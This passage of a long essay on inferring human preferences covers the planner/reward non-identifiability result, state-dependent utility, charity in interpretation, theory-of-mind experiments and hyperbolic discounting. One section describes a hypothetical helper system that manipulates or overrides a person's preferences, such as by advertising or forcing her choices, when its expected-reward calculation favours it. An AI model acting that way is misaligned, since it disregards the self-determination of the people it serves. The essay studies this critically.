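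An observer could instead require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, Anna might watch television by reflex on weekdays, wanting nothing, but on Saturdays want to do exactly what she does. Such a mixture can split the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion, including equally.

### From bits to odds

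Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from Proposition 8 that complexity fails to distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative. This is too strong, because two pairs of "comparable complexity" can have very different probabilities. A difference of d bits means prior odds of 2^d to 1. If c is 10, the propositions allow odds of up to 1,024 to 1, and no amount of behaviour will change those odds.

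The propositions also do not determine where the reasonable pair ranks. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it matches human judgements about what is rational, as the friend's account of Anna does. Suppose c is 10 and the reversal is 3 bits longer than the reasonable pair. The table covers only these five pairs and compares two cases, both consistent with the propositions.

| | Reasonable pair is the simplest, degenerate pairs 10 bits longer | Degenerate pairs are the simplest, reasonable pair 20 bits longer |
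|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pair | 89% | about 1 in 3 million |
| Its reversal | 11% | about 1 in 25 million |
| Three degenerate pairs together | 0.3% | over 99.9999% |

Occam's razor works tolerably well in the first case but is useless in the second. The paper claims that reality resembles the second case in Conjecture 9, which states that the complexity of a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with qualitative arguments but don't prove it. They point out that a formal proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", which would probably already solve the problem.

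The reversal is a difficulty even if the conjecture is false. A margin of 3 bits in favour of the reasonable pair leaves an 11% chance that Anna wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and the margin could instead favour the reversed pair. Engineers often describe a controller by a cost that it minimises. In a language built around minimisation, the shortest description of an agent might pair a minimising planner with −R. Predictions would be just as accurate, but a helper who took −R for Anna's reward would try to maximise it.

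The number of alternative pairs matters as well as the length of each. A thousand variants of the reasonable pair, each 10 bits longer, would together have about the same probability as the original. Some of these variants would have almost the same reward function, but others might reverse Anna's tastes only for food or only on Saturdays.

### Why a reasonable pair may be complicated

The first argument for the conjecture is that describing human bias takes a lot of information. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. An observer who knows only that anchoring exists can't correct for it. A full account of the planner has to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, and why, for instance, it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

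The policy might already contain all this information, so the second argument is that choosing a reasonable pair of planner and reward requires judgements that the policy doesn't determine. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about the rational response to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also affect how people judge their own values. Anyone who divides a policy into preferences and mistakes therefore adds information about their own culture, personality and recent history.

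The third argument is that philosophers, economists and psychologists have long looked for a simple, explicit method, and nobody has found one.

Christiano had reached a similar view of human error in 2015. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open. He wrote that the model of the person's errors is "the main affair" for anyone who hopes to do better than the person.

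Christiano thinks that noisy rationality is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving somewhere, but not for designing a city or running a company. He describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped, and doubts that a list of human imperfections would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Training such a model for accuracy, the usual method, wouldn't work because all compatible pairs of planner and preferences are equally accurate. Asking what the brain is optimising wouldn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what most people want from a helper.

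One of the three conference reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission objected that the constant c could be large, because a single number has to cover every operation, and asked for an upper bound. The published paper gives no bound and describes a reasonable language as one with a c that "we feel is intuitively low enough". The same reviewer thought the draft had not justified its key assumption that human biases remain complex even for someone who knows the whole policy. After reading Armstrong and Mindermann's response, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the score. The reviewer also considered the regret bound essentially the same as Everitt and colleagues' theorem and saw the argument about simplicity as the real contribution.

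Another reviewer complained that the paper contained no experiments with people. The reviewer also said that inverse reinforcement learning usually aims to match an expert's performance, and that existing methods do this without recovering the true reward. That is a fair description of the field, but it doesn't affect the paper's argument, which is about people who want to do better than the expert.

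### Whether Occam's razor could still be enough

Critics have replied that the conjecture may be false even if reasonable pairs are very complicated. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the reasonable pair might be the simplest way to generate it. In that case, the shortest program for Anna's policy would compute her reward function and her planner, then apply the planner to the reward function. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so its shortest program would include the same calculation plus a wrapper. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, as in the first case in the table of odds.

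They also object that the argument would discredit Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by laws that act on initial conditions. A degenerate theory could have empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens, or initial conditions that contain all of history and a law that does nothing. These theories are also at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, even though physics is complicated and unfinished.

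One answer is that physicists mainly want predictions, which are the same under all these theories, while a helper needs the division into planner and reward itself. Critics respond that physicists also need a division, because they want to know what would have happened under different initial conditions, and a law that only lists events gives the same answer whatever the conditions were. But the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already includes what the person would do in every situation, even those that never arise, and an observer who knows all of this still can't tell wants from mistakes.

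Another answer concerns the information in a reasonable pair, which is enough to compute how far Anna falls short of her own interests in every state. The same calculation gives trivial results for the degenerate pairs, with no shortfall anywhere for the indifferent and greedy planners and a loss of 1 at every step for the anti-greedy one. A program for the reasonable pair therefore has to be long enough to generate both her policy and a detailed map of her mistakes. If the map can't be derived simply from the policy, the program must be longer than the shortest program for the policy alone.

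The critics reply that this assumes what it sets out to prove. If the shortest program for the policy already works through a reasonable planner and reward, the map of mistakes follows simply. Both sides are right about the logic, so their disagreement is about what human brains are like. If brains contain something close to a reward that a separate planner tries to maximise, a search for the shortest program might find it. If Christiano's description is more accurate, the shortest program would simulate the interacting processes and contain neither a planner nor a reward. The second account seems more likely, and the failure to find a simple method so far is modest evidence for it, but it remains a guess about psychology.

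The critics' case is weaker for reversed preferences. They note that anyone can add two cancelling minus signs to any theory, and that Occam's razor favours the version without them. It does, but only by the few bits needed to encode the signs. This small margin is harmless in physics, where both versions make the same predictions, but it is a helper's only basis for serving Anna rather than working against her.

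### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Since Theorem 1 applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The agreement doesn't show that those assumptions are right.

A normative assumption can be modest. Examples are requiring τ to be positive and the principle of charity, by which philosophers interpret other people as mostly reasonable. Experiments that learn a planner from data often use a similar assumption by starting the search near noisy rationality.

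Two assumptions are enough to choose between the five explanations of Anna's evenings. If running is better for her than television on Saturdays, only two explanations remain: she wants to do exactly what she does, or she likes running but is tired after work. If watching television on weekdays is also a mistake, only the second remains. But these assumptions don't cover her lunches or her job, so an explanation could match the friend's account in the evenings and be degenerate everywhere else. Excluding such explanations one by one would amount to writing out the reasonable pair by hand.

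In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how much an algorithm could learn from a few labelled examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". In his optimistic scenario, the algorithm generalises from these labels to roughly the human concepts of preference, belief and bias. It can then use psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, which contain far more information about people than the labels do. Without the labels, an algorithm could treat all these texts as mere behaviour, like a dishonest politician's speech, which reveals something about the politician but shouldn't be taken literally.

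In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the human brain uses the same machinery for preferences and biases, and a few examples can't separate them. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste and has less in common with other biases, such as hindsight bias. An algorithm might then classify every labelled case correctly but go wrong on new ones. Greater intelligence would not help, because the fault would lie in the categories. Copying the way people interpret each other might avoid the problem, but the algorithm would first have to locate that ability in the brain, which raises the same difficulty.

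Armstrong doesn't say which scenario is more likely. In a comment on his post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences, so a difference between the two could point to a bias. This would reduce the number of labels needed but not eliminate them, since someone still has to decide whether Anna's actions or her approval is closer to what she wants.

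### Reading the agent's algorithm

An observer who can look inside the agent has more evidence than behaviour alone. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only one of Bob's 990 possible hands, the two remaining tens, would beat her. But Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

Alice may call because she wants to win Bob's money, or because she wants his affection and hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Both can explain the call if her beliefs also differ. If she wants the money, she has looked at the cards and expects to win, whereas if she wants Bob's affection, she has looked at his confidence and expects to lose. In either case she acts sensibly on what she believes, unlike the anti-greedy planner.

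Alice's algorithm could show what she wants. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both produce the same action here, but most readers would say without hesitation that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

The readers assume from its name that a variable called "probability of winning" represents Alice's chance of winning. With a brain, an observer would first have to work out what each pattern of activity represents, which is an old and unsolved problem. Watching Alice play other hands, especially ones where she knew Bob's cards, would probably settle the matter in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that drawing a conclusion from those hands would already require many normative assumptions about her.

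A later proposal, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, turns this idea into a general procedure. A short program scans the agent's code for three things:

- a component that takes the agent's history and returns a number;
- a component that takes a reward function and a history and returns an action;
- a guarantee that the agent chooses its actions by applying the second component to the first.

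If the scanner finds all three components, it returns the first as the agent's reward function; otherwise it returns a reward of zero. The scanner can be far shorter than the agent's code or the reward it extracts, so a simple assumption can yield a complicated reward function. This weakens the worry that an observer would have to write out the reasonable pair by hand.

No program can check the three conditions for every possible agent, and a programmer can disguise the structure. A human brain would almost certainly fail the test, so the scanner would report that Anna wants nothing. The proposed solution is a more complicated scanner that works on people and can draw on specific knowledge of human psychology, but nobody has built one. The conditions also don't require the agent to prefer higher numbers, so for an agent that minimises a cost, the scanner would return the cost as its reward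 and reverse the agent's preferences.

### When the helper can change the person

A helper who can influence Anna's behaviour has a further reason to care which explanation of it is true. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like those products.

Suppose a streaming service gets Anna to watch television on Saturdays too. She may still be rational and now want television, or she may still want to run and the service has overridden her judgement. Both explanations fit what she does before and after. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the second by keeping her reward function R the same throughout and letting her planner fail once the service intervenes. They say an action overrides her preferences if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour has high regret under R.

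A system that is nearly certain of R may still choose to override it. Let ε be the probability it gives to the alternative, that Anna will truly want whatever it makes her pursue. If it leaves her alone and she chooses well, she gets the best possible total under R, say 10. If it makes her pursue something else, the expected total is

ε × (total under the new goal) + (1 − ε) × (total under R)

Suppose the new goal is so easy to satisfy that it yields 100, while her total under R falls only to 8. With ε = 5%, the expected total is 5 + 7.6 = 12.6, so the system intervenes. Because it chooses the new goal, it can look for one that maximizes this sum.

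If Anna is not fully rational, the system can raise her total under R without the 5%, by taking over her decisions and making her run on weekdays. The paper's definition also counts leaving her to watch television on weekdays as an override, because her choices there have regret. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, so it gives the system no reason to leave the choice to her.

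## False beliefs that account for any choice

An observer can exclude perverse planners by assuming that Anna always does what she thinks is best. The observer still can't tell what she wants without knowing what she believes, because a false belief can make almost any choice sensible. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna.

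False beliefs can account for whole policies too. Under any reward function that makes one outcome better than another, Anna is perfectly rational whatever she does, provided she believes that the actions she takes lead to the better outcome and all others lead to the worse one. If her beliefs are unrestricted, a rational planner can fit every policy to every reward function, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's arbitrary planners can.

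### Probability times loss

Suppose Anna thinks it will rain with probability p. Let L be how much she dislikes getting wet and c how much she dislikes carrying an umbrella. She carries the umbrella if her expected loss without it, pL, is greater than c. If p = 0.2 and L = 10, she carries it whenever c is less than 2. The same is true if p = 0.8 and L = 2.5. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether she thinks rain is unlikely and hates getting wet, or expects rain and hardly minds getting wet.

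A weather forecast could distinguish these two explanations. If the forecast is four times as likely before a rainy day as before a dry one, it raises a 20% belief in rain to 50% and an 80% belief to 94%. The expected loss from going without an umbrella becomes 5 in the first case and about 2.4 in the second, so the person would carry an umbrella with a nuisance of 3 if the first explanation is true and leave it behind if the second is.

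But this test assumes that carrying the umbrella is equally annoying in all weathers. Anna might resent it mainly on dry days, when she has carried it for nothing:

| Explanation | Chance of rain | Wet, no umbrella | Carrying it in rain | Carrying it when dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain is unlikely but awful | 20% | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| Rain is likely but bearable | 80% | −2.5 | −0.25 | −4 |

Before the forecast, both explanations give −1 for carrying the umbrella and −2 for leaving it at home. After the forecast, the first gives −1 and −5, and the second gives −0.47 and −2.35. Leaving the umbrella at home is now five times as bad as carrying it under either explanation, so the forecast no longer helps us tell them apart.

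This works in general. Let f be an act, which leads to the outcome f(s) in state s, and let the utility U(s, x) of an outcome x depend on the state. The expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ P(s) U(s, f(s))

Now choose any positive number k(s) for each state, and define

P′(s) = P(s) / (k(s) Z) and U′(s, x) = k(s) U(s, x)

where Z = Σ P(s)/k(s) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The k(s) cancel, every expected utility is divided by the same Z, and the ranking of acts stays the same. In the table, k is ¼ for rain and 4 for dry weather. Because the observer can choose these numbers freely, any beliefs that give every state a positive probability will fit Anna's choices as well as her real ones.

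Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, point out that this remains true after learning. People who start from different versions of the probabilities and update by Bayes' rule arrive at different posteriors but have the same preferences. Watching Anna respond to evidence therefore doesn't reveal her beliefs unless the observer already knows something about how her utility varies between states.

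### How Savage obtains unique probabilities

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem seems to contradict the claim that false beliefs can account for any choice. Savage proved that if someone's preferences between acts satisfy seven postulates, those preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility under exactly one probability distribution. Economists and statisticians often cite it to justify treating probabilities as facts about a person that choices can reveal.

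The method infers beliefs from bets. If Anna will pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a euro when it rains, she appears to think that rain has a 20% chance. This assumes that a euro is worth the same to her in rain as in dry weather. If she instead thinks rain has an 80% chance but values a euro at ¼ when it rains and 4 when it is dry, the ticket is worth 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 to her. The 20 cents are also worth 0.2 × (0.8 × ¼ + 0.2 × 4) = 0.2 to her, so she will still pay up to 20 cents for the ticket.

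Savage's representation is unique because it uses a single utility function for all states. His postulate P4 requires that the event someone prefers to bet on not depend on the size of the prize. Karni and Schmeidler show how P4 can fail with an example based on life insurance. A man values money in proportion to its amount while he is alive, but the value of money left after his death is its square root. He can bet on an event with a 5% probability in which he is alive, or on one with a 33% probability in which he is dead. For a prize of $100, the first bet is worth 5 and the second 3.3, so he prefers the first. For a prize of $25, they are worth 1.25 and 1.65, so he prefers the second.

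An observer who saw him switch would know that his utility depends on the state. Anna's case is worse, because her choices would not reveal whether hers does. The two explanations in the table describe the same preferences, so if one satisfies Savage's postulates, the other does too. The theorem assigns her a 20% belief in rain even if she is really 80% sure.

Several economists have tried to recover the real belief by collecting more than ordinary choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution, and require these to be consistent with the person's actual preferences. Suppose we ask Anna whether she would carry the umbrella if the chance of rain were 50%. If rain is awful, carrying it gives −1 and leaving it gives −5, so she would carry it. If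 rain is bearable, carrying it gives −2.1 and leaving it gives −1.25, so she would leave it. Her answer separates explanations that her response to a real forecast could not, because the question fixes the probability, while a forecast only adjusts what she already believed.

According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique result, although another system that Karni and Schmeidler designed does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises their result using a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes are combinations of an outcome and a state. Anna would have to say, for example, whether she would rather be dry on a rainy day or unencumbered on a sunny one. Because she can't choose the weather, the observer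 has to trust that her answers reflect the preferences behind her real choices.

In work that began in 1961, Jacques Drèze stayed closer to actual choices by dropping Savage's assumption that people cannot influence which state occurs. A homeowner can make a fire less likely, and the effort she puts into preventing one shows how much worse a fire would be for her. Someone with such influence may also want to know the result of a lottery early, while she can still act on it, whereas someone without influence has no reason to care when she finds out. These choices provide the missing comparison between states, but only for states that people can influence, so they do not resolve the case of Anna's umbrella.

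Karni and Schmeidler also offer a normalisation, which sets the value of the first dollar gained to 1 in every state. A risk-averse investor buys some of a risky asset exactly when its expected return is positive under the resulting probabilities. Under this convention, both versions of Anna get a 20% chance of rain, which correctly predicts their investments. But Karni and Schmeidler stress that these probabilities need not match anyone's beliefs. The probabilities can change when the investor becomes richer, without any news about the weather.

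### Radical interpretation and charity

Philosophers reached the same problem by studying how people interpret language. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to understand a speaker from scratch. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts, but whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. He later extended the approach to desires. In a 1974 paper of the same name, David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a person could determine what the person believes, wants and means. In his version of charity, the interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires that someone with that life history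 ought to have.

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis explained why it isn't enough for an interpretation to fit a person's behaviour. He grouped possible worlds in which the person's evidence and behaviour are the same. The fit depends only on each group's total probability and the probability-weighted average value of its worlds. An interpreter can therefore swap both the probabilities and the values of worlds within a group without affecting the fit.

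Suppose Anna drops coins into a collection box for hungry children and never learns what happens to them. A charitable interpreter says she is 90% sure that the money buys food, which she values at 10, and sees a 10% chance that somebody burns it, which she values at −10. The expected value of donating is therefore 8. A perverse interpreter says she is 90% sure that somebody burns the money, which she values at 10, and sees a 10% chance that it buys food, which she values at −10. The perverse belief and the perverse desire cancel out, so the expected value is still 8 and she makes the same donation given the same evidence.

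Lewis proposed presuming that people's beliefs and desires are reasonable unless further evidence shows otherwise. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior over pairs of beliefs and reward functions, and it plays the same role as the prior on Anna's competence in the canteen example. Lewis also wanted the prior to favour natural categories, so that an interpreter would more readily attribute to someone a desire for a long life than a desire for a long life only if born on a Tuesday. This rules out many contrived swaps but not the one above, since burning money is as natural a category as buying food. To rule that one out, the interpreter also has to assume that people seldom want children to go hungry.

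People rely on such assumptions all the time, often with great confidence. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. The cousin probably does avoid scorpions. But so would someone who wants to be stung and believes that scorpions prevent stings, so successful predictions don't show that the charitable explanation is true.

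Charity is also an incomplete prior because it doesn't settle how to weigh a strange belief against a strange desire. Suppose the man in the shop wants either tuna or anchovies and misreads 2% of labels. If people like him want tuna 95% of the time, the probability that he took the anchovies by mistake is (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), or 28%. If they want tuna 99% of the time, it is 67%. An interpreter told only to be charitable would not know whether to use 95% or 99%, and the choice determines whether a mistake is the more likely explanation.

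Another objection is that charity makes people seem too much like their interpreter. Someone who has read only forged newspapers should have false beliefs, and an interpreter who assumes those beliefs are true will misread what the person wants. Richard Grandy proposed a "principle of humanity" in 1973, under which the interpreter attributes the errors that anyone would make in the person's position. Lewis's version also allows for such errors. Allowing for them gives a better prior, but the interpreter must know what evidence the person has seen and have a theory of how people learn from it.

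Davidson would have resisted calling charity a prior, because a prior is an opinion about a fact that could turn out otherwise, and he held that a creature can't have beliefs unless most of them are true. If he was right, Anna can't be completely perverse. But she could still make many local errors, which are the ones a helper cares about. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a system should help a man smoke if he wants to only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The system can't tell from a general presumption that the man is mostly right whether his belief about smoking is one of the exceptions.

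### The food-truck experiments

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues measured how people attribute beliefs and desires together. They showed participants short animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus where three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spaces. The student can see the near space but not the far one, which is behind a building. Based on the student's path, participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far space before he could see it.

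In the best-known animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, goes round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it on the other side of the building, although no Mexican truck appears.

In a simplified version, a single path is enough to infer both the student's preferences and what he expected to find. There are six ways to rank three trucks, and he may expect the far space to hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing, which makes 18 combinations. If he acts sensibly and minds the walk only a little, he passes the Korean truck only if he expects one he likes better, which leaves six combinations. He then finds the Lebanese truck and turns back, so he must prefer Korean to Lebanese food. The only remaining combination is that he expected the Mexican truck and ranks Mexican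 first, Korean second and Lebanese third.

The researchers' model carries out this kind of reasoning with probabilities. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes a similar calculation as

P(g, b | a) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) Π P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

Here g is the goal, and b and a are the sequences of beliefs and actions. The sum runs over the possible histories of the environment, s, and the product over time steps. Each action depends on the goal and the current belief. The last factor ties beliefs to the state of the world, so the observer can't invent a new belief for each step. (In its own experiments, *Grounding Language about Belief* goes further and assumes that the agent knows the environment perfectly, so that inferring the agent's beliefs becomes inferring the state.)

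Baker and colleagues used broad priors over the student's tastes and initial expectations, but the model's structure rules out far more than these priors do. In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs correctly, prefers shorter walks, and values a truck the same wherever it is parked. Without these constraints, his behaviour would also fit the explanation that he wanted Korean food all along and believed that the truck serves only customers who have first walked round the building.

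The model's predictions closely tracked participants' average ratings, somewhat more closely for desires than for beliefs. It also fitted better overall than the simpler alternatives Baker and colleagues tested. In one alternative, the student always knows where the trucks are, so there is no reason to walk round the building. In another, walking takes no effort, so even a faint hope would justify the trip, and the trip would reveal little. A third used only features of the student's movement, not beliefs or desires. In a second experiment, participants were told what an agent liked and had to work out from its path where hidden food carts were. The model fitted those judgements well too.

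These results show that people share a detailed and fairly consistent set of assumptions about how beliefs and desires produce action, much as Armstrong and Mindermann supposed. The student in the animations was a cartoon, so nobody could check whether participants had inferred his beliefs and desires correctly.

### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, which Rawat and Rust call "a strong identifying assumption". The assumption is plausible in a stable setting that people know well, since they have had time to learn from their mistakes.

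Suppose it rains on 20% of days, but Anna thinks it rains on 80%, and getting wet has a disutility of 2.5 for her. She will carry any umbrella whose nuisance is below 2. An observer who sees this and assumes rational expectations will infer that getting wet has a disutility of 10, and so will overestimate the value of a covered walkway to her by a factor of four. The observer will also predict that publishing the true rainfall figures won't affect her. In fact, the figures would lower her expected loss from going without an umbrella to 0.5, so she would stop carrying one with a nuisance of 1.

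### Assuming that the goal is known

An observer who knows the reward can infer beliefs from behaviour and then check them against the facts. Professional tennis is a promising setting for this because players have years of practice, strong incentives and an obvious goal. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing. On each serve, the player aims to the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does.

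Good tennis servers vary unpredictably among three directions. A player who does this deliberately and cares only about winning must believe that all three offer the same chance of success, because otherwise the player would always choose the best one. Anderson and colleagues estimated the real chances from match records and found that they were unequal for most of ten pairings of elite men.

They then looked for beliefs that would make the players' choices sensible, using three models in which players look ahead to the end of the serve, the point or the whole game. Looking ahead to the end of the game required very pessimistic beliefs. For Nadal's serves to Federer to look optimal, for example, his beliefs had to imply that he would win only 64% of his service games, when he actually won 79%. The model in which players look ahead to the end of the point required less distorted beliefs and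 fitted best in four of the ten pairings, more than either of the others. So even when the reward is known, an observer has to decide whether a player is far-sighted and pessimistic or short-sighted with more accurate beliefs.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' mistakes come mainly from false beliefs rather than poor planning. If Nadal knew the estimated chances when serving to Djokovic, planning one point at a time would raise his share of service games won from 71% to 92%, and planning the whole game would add almost nothing. Small advantages on each point add up, so a player who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games. But these gains assume that the receiver doesn't adapt, and nobody has tested them on court. The estimated beliefs are also a compromise, because the model uses the same numbers to explain both where the player serves and how the points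 turn out.

Other researchers disagree that the players make such mistakes. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) studied nearly half a million serves in 3,000 matches. They found that men's success rates were very close to equal across directions, as game theory predicts, and women's somewhat less so. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two studies' results to "muscle memory", their allowance for the possibility that recent serves affect the next one. When they leave it out, they find unequal chances of winning a point in only two of the ten pairings. Yet in eight of the ten, they found no significant evidence that recent serves affect the outcome of the next, and they suggest that receivers may adjust their position and cancel the effect. Their simulations show that the predicted gains survive a good deal of error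 in the estimated chances, but the case for widespread false beliefs is less secure than it appears from the headline figures.

The inferred beliefs also depend on the assumed reward. If a player saves energy for later games or enjoys a spectacular ace, a model that rewards only winning will represent these preferences as false beliefs about where to serve. Assuming that the reward is known is more reasonable in tennis than in almost any other setting, and much less reasonable when someone is choosing lunch.

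### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

An observer who doesn't know the reward in one situation may know it in another. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's beliefs about how the world works from their behaviour on tasks with known goals, then use those beliefs to infer unknown goals.

Suppose Anna is in a hotel shower with an unmarked tap. She turns it to the left and gets cold water. She may want cold water, or she may want hot water and think it is on the left. If the observer knows that she wanted hot water this time, the observer can infer that she thought it was on the left. If she later turns the tap to the right, the observer can infer that she wants cold water, provided she hasn't learned from the first shower. Reddy and colleagues likewise assume that beliefs stay fixed, an assumption that suits people who have practised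 with a system but still find it unintuitive.

Their method assumes noisy rationality and finds the believed transition probabilities that make the person's actions most likely. With a single task, it can produce a degenerate answer in which the person thinks every action leads straight to the goal. All actions are then equally good, so this belief is consistent with any behaviour, much as a constant reward is. Reddy and colleagues address this in two ways. They observe several tasks with different goals, because a belief that every action leads to the first goal can't explain why the person acts differently when pursuing the second. They also use a prior under which people may be wrong about which action has which effect, but expect only effects that some available action could really produce. Under this prior, Anna could confuse hot with cold in her shower, but she couldn't expect anything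 other than water to come out.

In simulations, the inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The prior helped when the simulated person's beliefs were similar to reality, which is when it is least needed. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes correct beliefs, failed to learn the rewards of agents with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used the learned beliefs. Inferring rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that the person's actual beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

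They also tested twelve people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known goal. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. They then added an assistant that replaced each command with one whose real effect matched what the player seemed to expect. With the assistant, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

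Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that the inferred beliefs were accurate. They may have been, but a player who understands the physics perfectly and reacts slowly would also act as if the game were slower. The method would attribute those slow reactions to false beliefs, because it assumes that players choose nearly optimally given what they believe. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would probably help a slow player whatever that player believed about gravity.

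## Separating preference from temptation and ignorance

People can also make systematic errors when their beliefs are correct. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models agents who may be wrong about the world and may also abandon plans they have made. The observer infers these failings together with the agent's preferences, choosing from a short list of failings that each have a fixed mathematical form.

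### Hyperbolic discounting

The discount factor γ shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. A hyperbolic discounter instead divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 to Anna today, so she would rather have $100 now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 = $3.44 and 100/31 = $3.23. She keeps that preference until the $100 is nine days away, when both offers are worth $10 to her. After that she prefers the $100, and on day 30 she takes it.

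An exponential discounter never switches like this, because delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by γ³⁰ and leaves their order unchanged. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restates a result from the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

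What Anna does about her impatience depends on whether she sees it coming. A naive agent plans as if her future self will rank the options as she does now. A sophisticated agent predicts her change of mind and plans around it. In Evans and colleagues' model, the value of action a in state s at delay d is

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where E is the average over what may happen next. The two types differ only in how they predict their own next action, a′. The naive agent assumes that she will choose as if the delay were still d + 1, while the sophisticated agent knows that the delay will by then be zero. Both are noisily rational, and both set d to zero when they actually act.

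### A walk past the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues place these agents on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the start than D2. The shortest route to the café passes D2, and a longer route avoids it. Alice sets out on the shortest route to the café but turns off at D2 and eats there. Beth takes the longer route and reaches the café.

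If the two branches are identical and Alice knows the area, her path makes no sense for a rational agent. Had she wanted a doughnut, D1 was closer, and had she wanted the café, she would have kept walking. But the path does make sense for a naive hyperbolic discounter. Suppose a doughnut is worth 4, a meal at the café is worth 10, and k = 1. D1 is three steps from the start and D2 four. The café is six steps away by the short route and eight by the long one. (These numbers are invented.)

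| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut at D1 | 4/4 = 1.00 | |
| Doughnut at D2 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Café by the short route | 10/7 = 1.43 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Café by the long route | 10/9 = 1.11 | |

Alice is naive, so she sets out for the café by the short route and gives in at the door of D2. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that the short route would end in a doughnut worth only 0.80 to her now, so she takes the long route, which is worth 1.11 and also beats going to D1.

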